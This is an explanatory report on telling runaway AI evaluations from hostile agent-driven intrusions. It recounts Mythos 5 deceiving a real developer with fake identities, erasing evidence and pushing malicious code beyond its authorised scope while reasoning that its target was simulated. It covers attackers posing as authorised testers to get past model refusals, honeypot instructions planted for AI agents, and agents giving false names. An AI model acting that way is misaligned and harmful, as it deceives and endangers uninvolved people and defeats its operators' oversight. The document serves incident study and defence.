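AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages, using automated scanning and expert reading. The Record reported that AISI had also begun scanning about 40,000 past evaluation samples. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had already scanned that many samples, containing close to four million messages. Neither outlet reports what the scanning found.

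Those figures work out to about 100 messages per past sample, compared with some 1,700 per run in July, so agents in the older tests had much less opportunity to stray. A clean result would be reassuring about those tests, but it would be weak evidence about tests as long as the one that went wrong.

### The October replays

AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings, then published separate studies on 23 October of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

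When a transcript grows too long for the model, the harness has the agent summarise its progress and continue from the summary. In the original run, the agent's summary called the developers "personas", carrying its own unsupported assumption forward as fact. Järviniemi and colleagues removed this wording and added up to 16 corrections, for example that the agent was on the live internet, that the developers were outside its authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI model inventing the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet.

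Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 corrections in place. But about four corrections were enough that, when the researchers stopped it and asked, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Other models also attacked in situations where they gave this answer, though less consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

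The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in only 3 of 25 replays. In Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, a clear prohibition had also worked far better than evidence that the target was real.

One reason for caution is that the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Another is that the corrected summary contradicted itself by still listing the malicious pull request among the agent's next steps, and a model might give more weight to its plan than to the corrections around it. But 16 corrections should have made a careful agent at least stop and check.

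The researchers also examined the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the repository with instructions for Claude, though real developers who use Claude often have such files. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Sometimes it argued that a real exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so its target could not be an outsider. All the bad arguments the researchers identified favored the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, and the model used more of them as the attack progressed. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but acknowledge that they have little direct evidence of what in the training caused it.

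To see whether the problem was limited to this incident, they also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges in which an outsider's software offered a tempting way in.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
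| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than it looks, since the model held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

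The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. AISI's data can't separate the two. This matters to maintainers because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still attack in a live-internet run that looks real.

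### Test or attack

AISI's agent lied to real people for more than a day, but AISI meant no harm, and there is a good argument for calling the whole episode a test. Attribution is supposed to identify somebody who can be held responsible and whose next move can be predicted, and a maintainer who hears "attack" will expect an enemy who may return. AISI had set a puzzle on its own network and had nothing to gain from the maintainer's program. It stopped the runs within an hour of learning what was happening. Even when the agent lied, it was trying to get a flag on a simulated server. Saying that the British government attacked a hobby programmer would therefore be badly misleading.

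This side can also dispute that the agent knowingly deceived anyone. The agent's notes called the developers personas, and a participant who believes that everyone in an exercise is fictional may lie to them without meaning to deceive a real person. In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

One piece of evidence that seemed to show deceptive intent has since weakened. The Record reported that a smaller model, which summarises Mythos 5's reasoning for human readers, had briefly refused to continue, citing social engineering and account compromise. AISI took this as supporting evidence that the reasoning was deceptive. In the October replays, similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. They may have been triggered only by the subject matter.

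The argument for "attack" starts from what happened to the maintainer. The malware was real and would have infected real people who had not agreed to take part. A purpose they knew nothing about could not have protected them. The agent also erased evidence when somebody challenged it and faked independent support, as an attacker would to get past a person who might refuse. AISI contributed by switching off the filters, opening the connection and setting no rules for its use. If a harmless purpose made such conduct a test, any operator could excuse the damage its agents did by citing the task it gave them.

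The replays make it much harder to accept that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. It attacked just as often in conditions where, if asked, it said that a real person would suffer. This does not prove that it knew this during the original run, because its answers did not match its behaviour, and neither directly shows what it believed. But the replays do suggest that it would have attacked even if it had known.

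"Attack" is the better word for what the agent did, whatever the agent knew, and "test" accurately describes what AISI was doing. An attribution that uses only one of these words will mislead somebody, because "attack" alone suggests a hostile operator and "test" alone suggests that the maintainer was never in danger. The maintainer was right to treat the pull request as an attack before knowing who was behind it. Learning later about AISI's role was a reason to add the operator's intent to the record, but the word "attack" still applied. AISI's own report calls the exercise an evaluation and the pull request an attempted supply-chain attack.

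## Intrusions run by people with hostile aims through AI agents

AISI could explain its agents' attack because it had launched the agents and was willing to say so. People who use agents to steal data don't admit it, so investigators have to identify them from whatever records exist. Three well-documented cases differ mainly in who held those records.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, the company's name for a campaign it detected on its own service. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reconstructed a breach of nine Mexican government bodies from files on the attacker's servers. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded. The intrusion began in Marimo, a notebook program for writing and running Python code.

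| | GTG-1002 | Mexican government | Marimo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Detected in September 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 May 2026 |
| Targets | About 30 organisations, a handful of them entered | Nine government bodies | One notebook server and the systems behind it |
| Main evidence | The provider's accounts, prompts and timing | Prompts, scripts and reports on the attacker's servers | Commands and connections at the attacked systems |
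| Model | Claude | Claude and GPT-4.1 | Unidentified |
| Operator | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The GTG-1002 operators chose the targets and left most of the remaining work to Claude. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The operators' framework was built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and divided each intrusion into small technical tasks for separate copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

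Humans approved the main decisions: the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to copy out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. An operator who approves an attack after reading that a particular company is vulnerable can't later say that the agent went beyond its instructions.

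The victims would have seen much less of this. The operators relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers, which don't identify Claude or any particular attacker. Only Anthropic had the accounts, prompts and request times. It noticed the campaign because the activity lasted so long, and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and warning the affected organisations.

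How Anthropic identified the operators is much less clear. Its full report states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, and its shorter announcement claimed high confidence. But the report gives no evidence that the group was Chinese or state-sponsored. It calls the operation well resourced and professionally coordinated, and mentions signs that the operators passed their access to other teams, but both could also be true of a large criminal business.

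The report also lists no network addresses, domains or file hashes, and security researchers criticised it for this when it came out. Without these details, defenders could not search their logs for the group, and outsiders could not compare it with groups they already tracked. The omission is partly excusable because common tools have no distinctive hashes and Anthropic shared information privately with the authorities and affected organisations, but the public still had to take the attribution on trust.

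Anthropic has since published more in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which lists indicators for several groups, including the addresses and domains they used. The report also calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than the original claim, though this may only be loose wording.

Anthropic says in its September report that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation, because a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage group had all run campaigns that until recently would have needed a team of skilled people. If the attribution of GTG-1002 relied partly on how professional it looked, that evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2025.

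A provider can sometimes learn a great deal about its users. Anthropic traced another espionage operation to Chinese speakers who were probably living in Changsha. It identified two as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. No victim could have learned that from its own logs. Anthropic also has many cases to compare. In a separate study, it summarised the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026.

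But an account may not belong to the person using it. The hacktivist, a French speaker who attacked European political parties, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The attacker's software rotated the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' own. A provider that identified the attacker by account alone would have blamed those owners.

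### The Mexican government breach

According to the security company Check Point, researchers discovered what had happened only after recovering material from servers that the attacker controlled. Gambit did not depend on Anthropic's records or the victims' logs. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* quotes Gambit's inventory, which includes 1,088 prompts from the attacker and the 5,317 commands that AI carried out in response, over 34 sessions on victims' live systems. There were also more than 400 attack scripts and 20 exploits, each for a different known flaw.

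These figures work out to about five commands per prompt, so the operator was closely involved. Claude Code ran around 75% of the remote commands, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned the collected data into 2,597 reports. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* quotes Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, as saying that these reports identified which internal targets the operator should attack next and which credentials to use.

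The operator's files are good evidence of what the operator tried to do, but weaker evidence of what was stolen. Live Science reports the theft of 195 million identities and tax records, but Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Organisations often deny breaches, but an AI agent's record of its own success also needs checking, as GTG-1002's operators found. The reported number of victims has also changed. Gambit's first figure was ten agencies and a financial institution, according to *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026).

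Dragos' *AI in the Breach* independently supports one part of the story, the intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey. Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed the intrusion at Gambit's request. It examined more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts that AI had written, and found that the intruder had seriously compromised the utility's office network.

While exploring that network, Claude came across a gateway to the industrial equipment. The operator had shown no interest in such equipment, but Claude recognised its importance, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords, none of which worked. If the attack had succeeded and interrupted the water supply, investigators might well have inferred that somebody meant to sabotage Mexican infrastructure. Even when the operator is hostile, the choice of target may reflect what the agent happened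 to find more than what the operator wanted.

Nobody has publicly identified the operator. Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. The prompts were in Spanish, as Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* notes, but that narrows the search very little. The number of people involved is also uncertain. Gambit describes a single operator and Live Science a small group, and a log of prompts doesn't show how many people typed them. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. The company could presumably see more about the account owners than Gambit could, but its spokesperson's statement named nobody.

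Investigators have learned more from ordinary mistakes. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, studied attacks on a Mexican transport organisation and other targets between April and June 2026. It appears to treat them as later work by the same attackers. Unit 42 started from an address that the intruder used to copy data out and found a security certificate for a domain with an unusual prefix. It then found other domains and servers that followed the same naming pattern, including a server with an unprotected chat interface for language models. Tracing attackers through their infrastructure, as in the Diamond Model, still works when an AI writes the attack scripts, because somebody has to rent the servers. Unit 42 uncovered more of the operation this way but did not identify a person behind it.

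### The Marimo intrusion

Sysdig had only what the attacked systems recorded. A flaw in Marimo let anyone who could reach the notebook server run commands on it without logging in. The intruder took two cloud credentials from the server and used them to fetch a login key from Amazon's service for storing secrets. The intruder then used the key to log in to a gateway server and from there copied an internal database.

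Clark gives the duration as under an hour, but the report's timeline runs for about 69 minutes. Forty-eight minutes passed between the end of the Marimo session and the first use of the cloud credentials. Clark thinks the intruder was moving the stolen values from one set of tools to another during that time. Clark credits an agent only with the later stages, so a person or a simple script could have carried out the break-in and handed over to the agent. Without the prompts, Sysdig could not tell how the human and the agent divided the work.

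It also could not tell who was responsible. The published indicators are one IP address on an Indonesian network and a range belonging to Cloudflare, whose service the intruder used as a relay. Twelve requests to Amazon within 22 seconds came from eleven addresses. Clark names no group or country, and The Hacker News (2026) refers only to an unknown threat actor.

Clark calls the intruder an attacker throughout, with some basis, since earlier attacks through the same flaw had taken the same route into cloud accounts. Nothing suggests that the intrusion was a test, but the evidence Sysdig published does not rule that out. Few investigators would have considered that possibility in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's announcement.

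### How to tell an agent from a person or a script

The case that an intruder is an AI agent depends on finding both speed and adaptation in the same activity. A fast intruder is probably not a person typing, but ordinary scripts can also be fast. Adapting to what it finds makes a simple script unlikely, though the intruder could still be a person.

Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's pace, which peaked at several operations per second, proved the use of an autonomous model. Anthropic already knew that a model was involved because the model was its own, but it could tell from the pace that nobody could have been reading each answer before the next step.

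Clark agrees that speed and parallel connections are equally typical of good scripts. Sysdig asked whether the commands had been written beforehand or during the attack. Clark bases the answer on four features of the last stage, which consisted of eight sessions on the gateway server within 113 seconds.

The intruder read a file containing a database password and used the password in its next commands. On Amazon's service, it asked for a list of secrets and requested one of them 20 seconds later. Someone writing a fixed script could not have known in advance which secret to request, although a script with enough logic could have searched the list.

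The commands also seemed to be written to produce output for a machine to read. The intruder separated the results with dashed lines, cut long listings to 30 or 40 lines, switched off page-by-page display and discarded error messages. People at a terminal rarely need to do this, but an agent can only read a limited amount of text and has to tell one result from the next. Clark accepts that a careful human's script could include any one of these habits, and relies on the combination as evidence.

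One block of commands opened with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", which reads like a thought about the next step and has no use in a prepared script. Clark argues that a human working from six addresses at sub-second speed could not have left it. But the same passage puts the pace at one block every ten seconds, which a person pasting prepared text could manage. The comment is still odd, and an agent explains it well. It doesn't show that the operator's native language is Chinese, because it could equally come from the model's training.

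The remaining feature is weaker evidence than Clark suggests. The intruder copied a table called "credential" from a database that nothing on the server had described. Clark takes this for a model's guess about what such databases usually contain, but the intruder had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there. That would still suggest that something was reading the results and reacting to them, but it would not be evidence of guesswork.

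Self-correction is another common sign. In a separate campaign against Brazilian financial companies, Unit 42 saw an intruder try nine versions of the same tunnelling tool within two hours. Unit 42 also found exploit files whose names ended in words like "creative" and "careful", as if someone had asked a model for different approaches. Human programmers also fix failed scripts and choose strange file names, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

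Defenders can also set up a honeypot, a decoy computer that invites attack so that its owner can study the attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI, put on the public internet. It contained instructions addressed to language models, such as one to use a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. An ordinary script could not interpret the instruction. A human could, but would need time to read it and type a reply, whereas the agents in Palisade's own trials typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

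Over about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible agents, roughly one in a million. One intruder followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a human playing along. Speed alone would not have distinguished agents from ordinary scripts, most of which were also faster than 1.7 seconds.

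The numbers date from 2024 and early 2025 and cover one kind of server, so they don't show how common such attacks are now. The time limit may also be out of date, because it came from agents running on GPT-4o, and models that reason longer before acting are slower. At one block every ten seconds, the intruder in the Marimo case would have looked more like Palisade's probable human than like its agents.

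### Identifying the model

Planted instructions have become less useful as models have learned to recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an instruction could get an attacking agent to reveal which model it was running on. In 30 runs with five models, no agent named its model correctly. The agents sent something to the requested address 27 times, including empty messages and false names, so a planted instruction can still show that an agent is present. But they recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate them, and many concluded that they were in a honeypot.

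Pasquini and colleagues propose a less obvious trap. A decoy service offers something valuable, such as a set of login keys, but first requires some ordinary paperwork. The visitor has to name the model it runs on and then write, say, a log entry and a note on how to undo a change. They measure how well each step g separates attackers by the expected difference between the answers of two different configurations, c and c′:

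δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))]

A configuration is a combination of model and harness. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two distributions of answers differ. The result is 0 if all configurations answer the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap.

To identify the model, the researchers take the first plausible name the agent gives, ignoring the names of retired models and others that agents often borrow. If the agent gives no plausible name, they count the runs of two to five characters in its writing, compare the counts with stored samples from known models, and choose the closest match. In laboratory attacks by 15 models, this method was right in 90 to 92% of runs on the two traps that collected both names and writing. Using the writing alone, it was right about half the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

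In about a third of the runs, the agents gave at least one false name, though no one had asked them to lie. On one trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude. A victim who finds "claude" in a connection log and complains to Anthropic may well be contacting the wrong company.

Attackers can also order their agents to lie. When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. It recovered to 79% when they ignored any name that had no stored writing sample. This worked because none of the false names in the experiment had one. An attacker who told the agent to use the name of a well-known model would probably still be believed.

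Other traps identify the harness by how it handles data. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so the agent later tries to log in with a shortened version. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply. Using probes like these, Pasquini and colleagues picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

An unreleased model, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, would be harder to identify, because the comparison would return the closest known model. *Trace*, another method that Pasquini and colleagues summarise, has a similar limitation. It recognised the model family from an intruder's commands in 98% of sessions, but the test covered only seven models and one type of exercise.

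Even a correct answer would identify only the attacking software, not its operator, and Pasquini and colleagues say explicitly that this is all they are trying to do. Several of the groups in Anthropic's September report, for example, used the same free hacking framework, PentAGI. Knowing the model does help a victim, because its provider may have records of the account and the prompts. If the model is one that anyone can download and run privately, there may be no such records.

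### Attackers who pose as testers

A model may refuse to help with a crime, so attackers have a reason to present the crime as something else. The GTG-1002 operators said they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests. The attacker in the Mexican case first described the work as part of a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. When Claude objected to some requests, the attacker presented them as authorised security research. According to the wiki article *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, Claude sometimes asked for evidence of permission and declined to build certain tools, but the campaign continued.

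Attackers can plausibly pose as authorised testers because real testers use the same tools and make the same requests, and the model usually can't check who is asking. Dividing the work into small tasks makes the pretence more plausible. In the GTG-1002 campaign, each task looked legitimate on its own, and the copies of Claude doing the work did not see its wider purpose.

The transcript of an intrusion may contain a prompt that describes a test, the model's reasoning about the scope of that test, and a final report that lists findings like a consultant's. All three go back to one statement by the operator, so a reader can't use the model's reasoning or report to confirm that the statement was true.

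Earlier attackers forged technical evidence to make investigators blame somebody else. The operators in these two cases only had to persuade the model, and probably gave little thought to who might read the transcript later. That makes misleading evidence more common, because talk of a test can appear in a hostile operator's transcripts even if the operator never planned to mislead an investigator. Such talk also appears in the transcripts of real evaluations, so by Heuer's method it does little to distinguish an attack from an evaluation.

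Documents outside the transcript can also mislead investigators. One criminal in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, an investigator who checked the story would find real payments from the victims for security work, even though those payments did not authorise the theft.

An attacker can even work through an AI tester's accounts. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 tricked an AI company's automated evaluation sandbox into revealing its API keys for several model providers, then used them to attack both that company and unrelated targets. A provider that traced those attacks by account would have found a business that tests AI models, and could easily have concluded that an evaluation had got loose.

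## Which evidence separates a test from an attack

A trace helps an investigator tell a test from an attack only if it turns up more often under one explanation than under the others. A criminal using an AI tester's accounts leaves the tester's name in a provider's logs, and a runaway evaluation can make a network look as if professional thieves had broken into it. The table compares the best-documented cases on this basis. "Unknown" means the published evidence does not settle the point.

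| Trace | OpenAI at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three | AISI | GTG-1002 | Mexico | Marimo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Escaped evaluation | Misconfigured evaluation | Live-internet run | Hostile operator | Hostile operator | Unresolved |
| Target linked to an exercise | Present | In two of three | Present | Absent | Absent | Unknown |
| Stolen credentials reused | Present | Present | Attempted | Present | Present | Present |
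| A way back in | Present | In one of three | Attempted | Present | Unknown | Unknown |
| Traces disguised or erased | Present | Absent | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Relays hiding the source | Present | Unknown | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Present |
| Money demanded or data sold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Benchmark or contest wording | Present | In one of three | Elsewhere on GitHub | Only in prompts | Only in prompts | Absent |
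| Records at a lab or institute | As operator | As operator | As operator | As AI provider | As AI provider | Unknown |

Nobody has published comparable detail about an authorised penetration test or a customer's agent that exceeded its task, so those explanations have no column.

Almost every intruder reused stolen credentials, so that row doesn't help distinguish a test from an attack. In the row on disguise, all the documented cover-ups happened during tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect. This is probably because investigators could read the test agents' transcripts and see what the agents were trying to hide, whereas Sysdig had only the commands on the attacked machines. Hostile operators presumably hide things at least as often as test agents do.

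The absence of a ransom demand is also weak evidence of a test, because spies never send one and extortionists may wait weeks before they do. Nobody has reported a sale of data in any of the hostile cases either. An agent under test might even steal money, since Claude looked for payment credentials when it needed a phone number.

The choice of target is more informative, but the investigator has to look at what the intruder took as well as how. At Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, one agent downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another used a forged token to fetch a 731 MB file from a user's account. Both would look like ordinary data theft on a network monitor, but the files belonged to the CyberGym benchmark, an unusual target for a thief given everything else Hugging Face stores.

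Benchmark wording found on the victim's machines also favours a test, for now. The hostile operators mentioned security testing only in their prompts, which the victims could not see, but a future attacker could leave such wording on the victim's machines.

Repeated commands and other clumsy behavior mostly show that an agent was at work. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, lists several signs from the Hugging Face intrusion, including retries of actions that had already succeeded and expert moves followed by malformed commands. It recommends using them as context for other alerts and advises against blocking anything based on them alone. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists similar signs, including parallel execution and invented log entries.

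Agents doing ordinary work also behave this way. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a company's data agent that kept asking for more rows from a tool that showed only the first 20. Every query succeeded, so the agent received no error that might have stopped it. A defender who saw 254 identical queries could reasonably suspect an agent, but could not tell from them whether anyone was testing it.

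### How hard each trace is to fake

A trace is stronger evidence of an intrusion's source when it is hard for anyone else to fake and when few operators could have left it without meaning to deceive. The list below ranks traces roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Trace | Difficulty of faking | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in an operator's run logs that match the victim's logs in content and time | Very high: the forger needs to control both sets of records | One operator |
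| A random credential stolen from the victim, found among an operator's run files | High: the forger has to get into the operator's systems | One operator, or a fellow victim |
| An attack program stored on a company's internal server | High, for the same reason | One company, as source or fellow victim |
| An AI provider's account records | Moderate: a stolen key is enough | One customer, or whoever stole the key |
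| Submissions to a scorer | Moderate: the forger has to run a copy of the benchmark | A benchmark |
| Files opened and files ignored | Moderate: the forger has to leave valuable data alone | A benchmark |
| An internal hostname in the attack files | Low, once the forger knows the name | One company, as source, fellow victim or scapegoat |
| No demand for money | Low: the forger only has to wait | Nobody |
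| Benchmark names, labels and comments | Very low | A benchmark at most |
| Similar code, repetition, speed | Very low | A type of tool at most |

Captured flags could be much stronger evidence than they are now. Wijk and colleagues explain that ExploitGym's flags came from a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret value and some input into a string nobody can predict without the secret. The agents worked out the formula, and one of them confirmed that a flag computed with the default seed matched the real one. Anyone who knows the default seed can compute valid flags, so a flag made with it identifies only the benchmark. If each lab used its own secret seed, a flag found on a victim's systems would point to one lab, and that lab could check it in seconds.

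An agent's behaviour can suggest that an intrusion was a test, but a victim can identify the operator with confidence only by matching its own records with the operator's. The strongest counterexample is the file that Kane found, which pointed to OpenAI without any help from the company. Even that file left open whether OpenAI was the source of the intrusion or another victim.

The matching is still useful after an admission, because a claim of responsibility is more credible when the claimant can produce something that only the intruder and the victim would know. SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from a volunteer-run security centre, advised treating OpenAI's July announcement sceptically because such disclosures "double as capability marketing." A company is unlikely to invent a break-in at a business partner for publicity, but the general caution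 is sound.

OpenAI could identify the stolen credentials, and it could not have copied them from Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, which contained no credentials, addresses or account names. The companies' first accounts were harder to match. The Record pointed out that they described materially different attack paths, with OpenAI reporting stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw, and Hugging Face reporting a malicious dataset. Someone comparing the accounts might have concluded that these were different intrusions, because each described only part of a long campaign. The credentials were a much better basis for comparison.

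### Olympic Destroyer and the forged header

In February 2018 malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The Games' website went down, visitors could not print their tickets, and reporters lost their Wi-Fi. Within days, researchers had found features in the code that pointed to China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a casebook entry from the NATO-affiliated centre CCDCOE.

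Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined these clues one at a time. The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt, a name similar to those used in an earlier bank theft by Lazarus, a North Korean group. It also wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as Lazarus's tools did. But the security company BAE Systems had already published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

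Another company, Intezer Labs, found that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. That tool was based on Mimikatz, which is free to download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. The code also loaded four data structures from a published exploit into memory but never used them. Talos thought these were probably planted to mislead analysts, but said they could be left over from an abandoned feature. It concluded that the software alone was not enough to identify who was responsible.

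The most convincing clue in Olympic Destroyer had demonstrably been planted by a forger. Microsoft's linker, the program that assembles compiled code into a finished file, writes a hidden list, called the Rich header, of the tools that produced the file and how many pieces each contributed. *The devil's in the Rich header*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reports that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus sample. Programs with the same header normally come from the same build environment, so the match looked like near-conclusive evidence of a shared origin.

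Kaspersky then checked the header against the rest of the file. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, from the late 1990s. But the file referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist then, and it began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. A rebuilt copy had a completely different header. Kaspersky concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from the Lazarus sample.

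Another version of the wiper, apparently compiled shortly after the attack, had a genuine header and no longer waited an hour before shutting the computer down. Kaspersky suspects that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

Kaspersky's analysts had spotted the match on 13 February but held back because it seemed too good to be true. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) announced the forgery on 9 March. The discovery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not show who had planted it. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

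The forger had copied traits that analysts were known to look for. Anyone who wants to disguise a break-in as a runaway test can now do the same, because the benchmark papers, Hugging Face's timeline and lists of signs like Elastic's are all public. An attacker could go further than copying a header by actually running a public benchmark and steering its agents towards the chosen victim. The flags and submissions would then be real, and an analyst would find no inconsistency on the victim's side.

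### A worked example

Probability shows how far behavioural traces can take an investigator. All the numbers here are illustrative. Let T be the explanation that somebody's test went astray, and H that the operator was hostile. The likelihood ratio of a trace is the chance of seeing it under T divided by the chance of seeing it under H. If the traces are independent of one another under each explanation, the ratios multiply:

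odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose that one agentic intrusion is a stray test for every 50 that are hostile, and that the victim finds three traces.

| Trace | Chance if a test | Chance if hostile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that name a benchmark | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| No demand for money in the first week | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Stolen secrets left in public storage | 40% | 10% | 4 |

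The ratios multiply to 80, which turns odds of 1 to 50 into 80 to 50, or a 62% chance of a test. But the victim still does not know which organisation to contact. If ten organisations run tests like this and are equally likely to be the source, each has about a 6% chance.

One of them, Lab A, now finds a randomly generated access token among its run files, and the victim confirms that the intruder stole that token. Suppose the chance of this is 80% if Lab A's agents were responsible and 0.1% if they were not. The 0.1% allows for an outsider having broken into the lab as well, or an agent having picked up the token where a thief had left it. The finding is therefore 800 times as likely if Lab A's agents were responsible, which raises the probability that Lab A was the source from 6% to 98%. If a search with an 80% chance of finding the token had found nothing, that probability would have fallen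 to about 1%, so negative answers from labs are also useful.

The three traces are unlikely to be independent, however. A hostile operator who searches for benchmark material is probably after exploits, and somebody like that seldom sends a ransom note. The same operator may be using the same careless agents that leave secrets in public. The correct calculation takes each trace given the ones before it:

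P(t₁, t₂, t₃ | H) = P(t₁ | H) × P(t₂ | t₁, H) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂, H)

If 90% of the hostile operators who search for benchmarks make no early demand for money, the second ratio falls from 2 to 1. If 20% of those also leave secrets in public, the third falls from 4 to 2. The combined ratio is then 20, and the chance that the intrusion was a test is 29%.

Imitation weakens the evidence more. Suppose that one hostile operator in 100 tries to look like a test and manages to produce all three traces nine times out of ten. The chance of seeing all three in an attack then rises from about 0.2% to 1.1%, because the few imitators account for most of the attacks that show them. If one operator in five does this, the traces no longer help distinguish a test from an attack.

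| Assumption | Chance of a test, after the three traces | Chance that Lab A was the source, after the credential match |
|---|---|---|
| Independent traces | 62% | 98% |
| Partly dependent traces | 29% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 hostile operators imitates a test | 24% | 95% |
| 1 in 5 does | 2% | 61% |
| Independent traces, but prior odds of 1 to 500 | 14% | 92% |

The credential match remains good evidence until imitation becomes common. A 61% chance that Lab A's agents were responsible is too low to justify naming the lab in public. The next step would be to compare the victim's logs with the lab's transcripts. If the same commands appear in both at the same times, and such a match is 200 times more likely if the lab's agents were responsible than if they weren't, the chance rises to 99.7%.

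The starting odds are the least certain number in the example, because nobody has properly counted stray tests or hostile intrusions. Their exact value matters less than including a runaway test among the possible explanations. Before July 2026, many investigators would in effect have given that explanation odds of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

### What a victim can do in the first days

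A victim should treat the intruder as hostile whatever the traces suggest. It should contain the intrusion and file any legally required report without waiting for attribution, which can proceed at the same time.

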